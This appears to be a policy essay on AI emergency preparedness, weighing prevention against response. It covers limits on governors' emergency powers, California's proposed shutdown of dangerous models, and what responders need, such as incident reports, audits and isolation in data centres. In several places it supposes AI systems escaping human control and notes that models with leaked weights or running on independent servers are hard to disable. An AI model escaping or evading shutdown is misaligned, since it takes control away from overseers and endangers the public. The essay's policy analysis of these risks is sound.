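Governments use a similar remedy in banking. Deposit insurance encourages risk, but governments usually keep it, supervise the insured banks and charge them premiums, which can be higher for riskier banks. AI developers could likewise pay towards public preparedness according to the risks they create. Many preparations also do little to rescue a careless developer. If a hospital switches to paper forms when an AI model fails, this helps its patients, but the developer still loses customers.

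Politicians may be more likely to neglect preparedness than to use it as an excuse for weak prevention. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. None of this evidence comes from AI, and so few countries have prepared for an AI crisis that it would be hard to test whether those countries are more careless about prevention.

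### Emergency powers and fear

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half said development should pause. A governor with frightened voters might declare an emergency after an alarming but minor incident.

Kevin Frazier set out ways to limit emergency declarations in an October 2026 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Many American states wrote their emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but the laws often cover any man-made event that threatens life or property. Many also let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

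Several states limited these powers only after governors had used them against Covid-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Frazier argues that reforms made during a crisis become needlessly partisan, and that states should therefore settle the limits for AI emergencies now.

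In November, California published its own proposals, which would let the state halt a dangerous AI model, a power it does not have today. They need the legislature's approval (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

| | Frazier's limits on governors | California's proposed shutdown power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Objective, verifiable findings, for example by a technical body independent of the company | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control |
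| Outside check | The declaration lapses unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days | The order takes effect at once, but the developer can challenge it in court |
| Duration | A fixed period, with a new vote and new evidence for each renewal | Until the imminent danger has passed |
| Scope | Only powers that the law lists for AI incidents, without the most sweeping ones | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |

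The two sets of limits would work well together. Under California's plan, somebody has to judge when the danger has passed, and officials who ordered a shutdown may be slow to admit it is no longer needed. An expiry date would force them to justify keeping it in place.

A rough calculation supports short deadlines. Suppose a state has one real AI emergency in ten years, and its warning system detects 90% of real emergencies but gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary weeks. Over ten years, the system would produce about five false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so roughly six alarms in seven would be false. Officials should therefore start with measures they can reverse quickly.

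Frazier says his limits would still let a governor respond in the first hours of a genuine crisis. This is hard to reconcile with his demand for independent findings, since OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to trace the July attack. He also thinks a developer's internal warning should not justify a declaration without independent scrutiny, but such a warning may be the only early sign that an AI system is escaping. It might be better to let officials act on provisional evidence for two or three days, then require independent findings before they continue.

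Governments that lack new emergency powers can still use older ones, as the export-control order against Anthropic in June showed. A narrow power with written limits is probably safer than an old law that officials stretch to cover an emergency.

A mechanism for shutting down a model also creates a risk. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown order without clear standards could disrupt the many businesses that depend on the model. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* Jackson draws on, observed that an extra safety device can interact with the rest of a system in ways its designers did not expect. For example, an attacker who stole an official's credentials might use the shutdown mechanism to disable a model in every hospital at once. Using the mechanism should therefore require approval from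 more than one person.

### Slow harms and present harms

Crisis plans need a moment to start, and harms that accumulate slowly may never provide one. Mengesha gives the example of psychological harm that develops in vulnerable groups through sustained AI use. Leading developers' safety policies contain no explicit trigger for responding to it.

Part of the answer is that resilience covers more than crises. Jackson expects frequent AI accidents. Two hundred accidents costing $50 million each would do $10 billion of damage, perhaps without activating any emergency plan. He recommends everyday precautions, such as a limit on how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, and he counts help for displaced workers as part of a country's resilience. Manual fallbacks also slow the gradual loss of human skills, because staff practise working without AI.

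The objection that preparedness weakens prevention remains strong for slow harms that only ordinary politics can address, such as a gradual loss of human influence. If planners claim to cover these harms, they may give politicians an excuse not to act on them.

Critics also worry that planning for disasters takes money and attention from people AI is already harming, such as job applicants rejected by a biased tool. Such diversion happened before Covid-19, when the British government moved emergency planners to preparations for leaving the EU without a deal, which delayed work on pandemic influenza. But Hancock told the Covid-19 inquiry that the same preparations later helped keep intensive-care medicines from running out.

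Measures that are also useful in ordinary years are easier to defend. Suppose paper procedures save a group of hospitals €1 million in each of three ordinary computer failures a year, and would save €100 million in an AI crisis that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected savings are €4 million a year, of which €3 million comes from ordinary failures. Jackson makes a similar point about biosecurity, which also protects people from natural diseases.

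A specialised team for tracking escaped AI systems has no everyday use. It would also compete for the few officials who understand the technology and could otherwise investigate biased hiring tools. A government can still decide the team is worth the money, but it should compare the team with those investigations as well as other emergency plans.

### Three views on what should come first

People who put prevention first are often worried about extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would be left to carry out a recovery plan, and the expected-loss model supports putting prevention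 first.

Mengesha, who wants much more preparedness, agrees that prevention dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. He adds that even prevention that is 99% reliable is unlikely to contain every failure. If safeguards have a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent dangerous events, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. This is a good reason to prepare for failures that people can survive. If a single failure would be fatal, it is a better reason to have fewer dangerous events or much stronger safeguards. Safeguards that were 99.99% reliable would reduce the chance of at least one failure from 63% to about 1%.

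Supporters of a ban would also need some response capabilities, because someone would have to detect and stop secret attempts to build a prohibited model.

Jackson instead bases the case for resilience on competition between countries and companies. He argues that the winner of the race to advanced AI could still fall behind if accidents and misuse consume most of the benefits. For example, two countries might each gain 100 a year from AI. The leader starts five years earlier but loses 95 a year to such harms, leaving 5. The follower loses 5% less, or 90.25, leaving 9.75. The follower's total net gain would overtake the leader's a little over five years after the follower starts.

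The result depends heavily on the size of the losses. If the leader lost only 20 a year, a follower with 5% lower losses would gain just 1 a year and need 400 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less for competition when AI causes little damage, but he considers resilience a hedge because nobody knows how much damage AI will cause.

Jackson also argues that resilience need not slow innovation, because many of the measures concern how organisations use AI, not how developers build it. This is broadly right, but such measures move some of the burden from developers to users. A hospital that keeps a manual system alongside its AI tools pays for both. Jackson acknowledges that a company may not bother to protect itself if a careless business partner can still pass on a failure. He suggests that companies work together or that governments take the lead. Governments could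 do so through binding rules, for example.

Jackson sets extinction aside and says his paper is not an argument against prevention. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about which futures deserve attention. Readers who think extinction is likely will find Jackson's scenarios irrelevant, and a ban will seem excessive to those who expect frequent but limited accidents.

A third group wants both binding rules and response powers. FAS recommends stricter oversight of the most capable systems, including rules on security and incident reporting, and investment in crisis response because "even well-governed systems will fail". In Congress, three representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, it would require safety frameworks and incident reports from leading developers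 and let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The outline needs a clearer trigger, because officials could reasonably disagree about what those words cover.

This combined approach also has drawbacks. Developers would pay for testing and users for fallbacks, and a government with too few staff might do both prevention and preparedness badly. But the approach depends less on a forecast, because it offers some protection whether the next failure is a faulty update or an AI system escaping control.

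### What responders need from regulation

In the first example, each measure made the other less valuable, but they can reinforce each other when regulation supplies something that responders need. Suppose a response plan halves the damage when it works, but works only one time in five without prompt reports from developers. The plan alone lowers the expected loss from 10 to 9. A reporting rule alone saves nothing if nobody is ready to act on the reports. With both, the plan might work four times in five and lower the expected loss to 6, saving 4 rather than the 1 saved by the plan alone.

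California's proposals contain several rules of this kind. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists many of them.

| What responders need | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- |
| Early warning | Developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days |
| Knowledge of the model | Licensed auditors get access to models and give regulators unredacted findings |
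| Employees who will speak up | Whistleblower protection extends to contractors and former employees |
| A shutdown that works | Developers of large systems demonstrate that they can stop their models |
| Authority | The state can order a shutdown if a company refuses to act |

Giving auditors access helps only if they are independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, who might otherwise stop working with them. The panel behind the recommendations suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Whistleblower protection also depends on employees knowing where to report. In one scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, worried employees at a developer say nothing to the government because they don't know whom to contact.

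Responders also need technical tools, which a law can require but which must be built before a crisis. Jackson points out that firefighters may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building, but cutting power to a data centre that seems to host a harmful AI agent is much more complicated. The data centre may run systems for many other customers, and operators may be unable to tell whose system is causing the trouble. He recommends that data centres develop ways to isolate a single customer's system. A regulator could make this a condition of running a large data centre and have it tested every year.

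Preparedness can improve regulation in return. Exercises expose gaps in the law. Under California's plan, the Office of Emergency Services would also investigate after every shutdown order and update its safety guidance, so inspectors could check other models for the same weakness.

Some preventive rules have to work for a response to be possible. *AI Emergency Preparedness* warns that the theft or leak of a powerful model's weights could seriously undermine the government's ability to respond, so any shutdown plan has to include security at the developer. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that California's own document acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. An early report could still help hospitals and banks protect themselves from those models.
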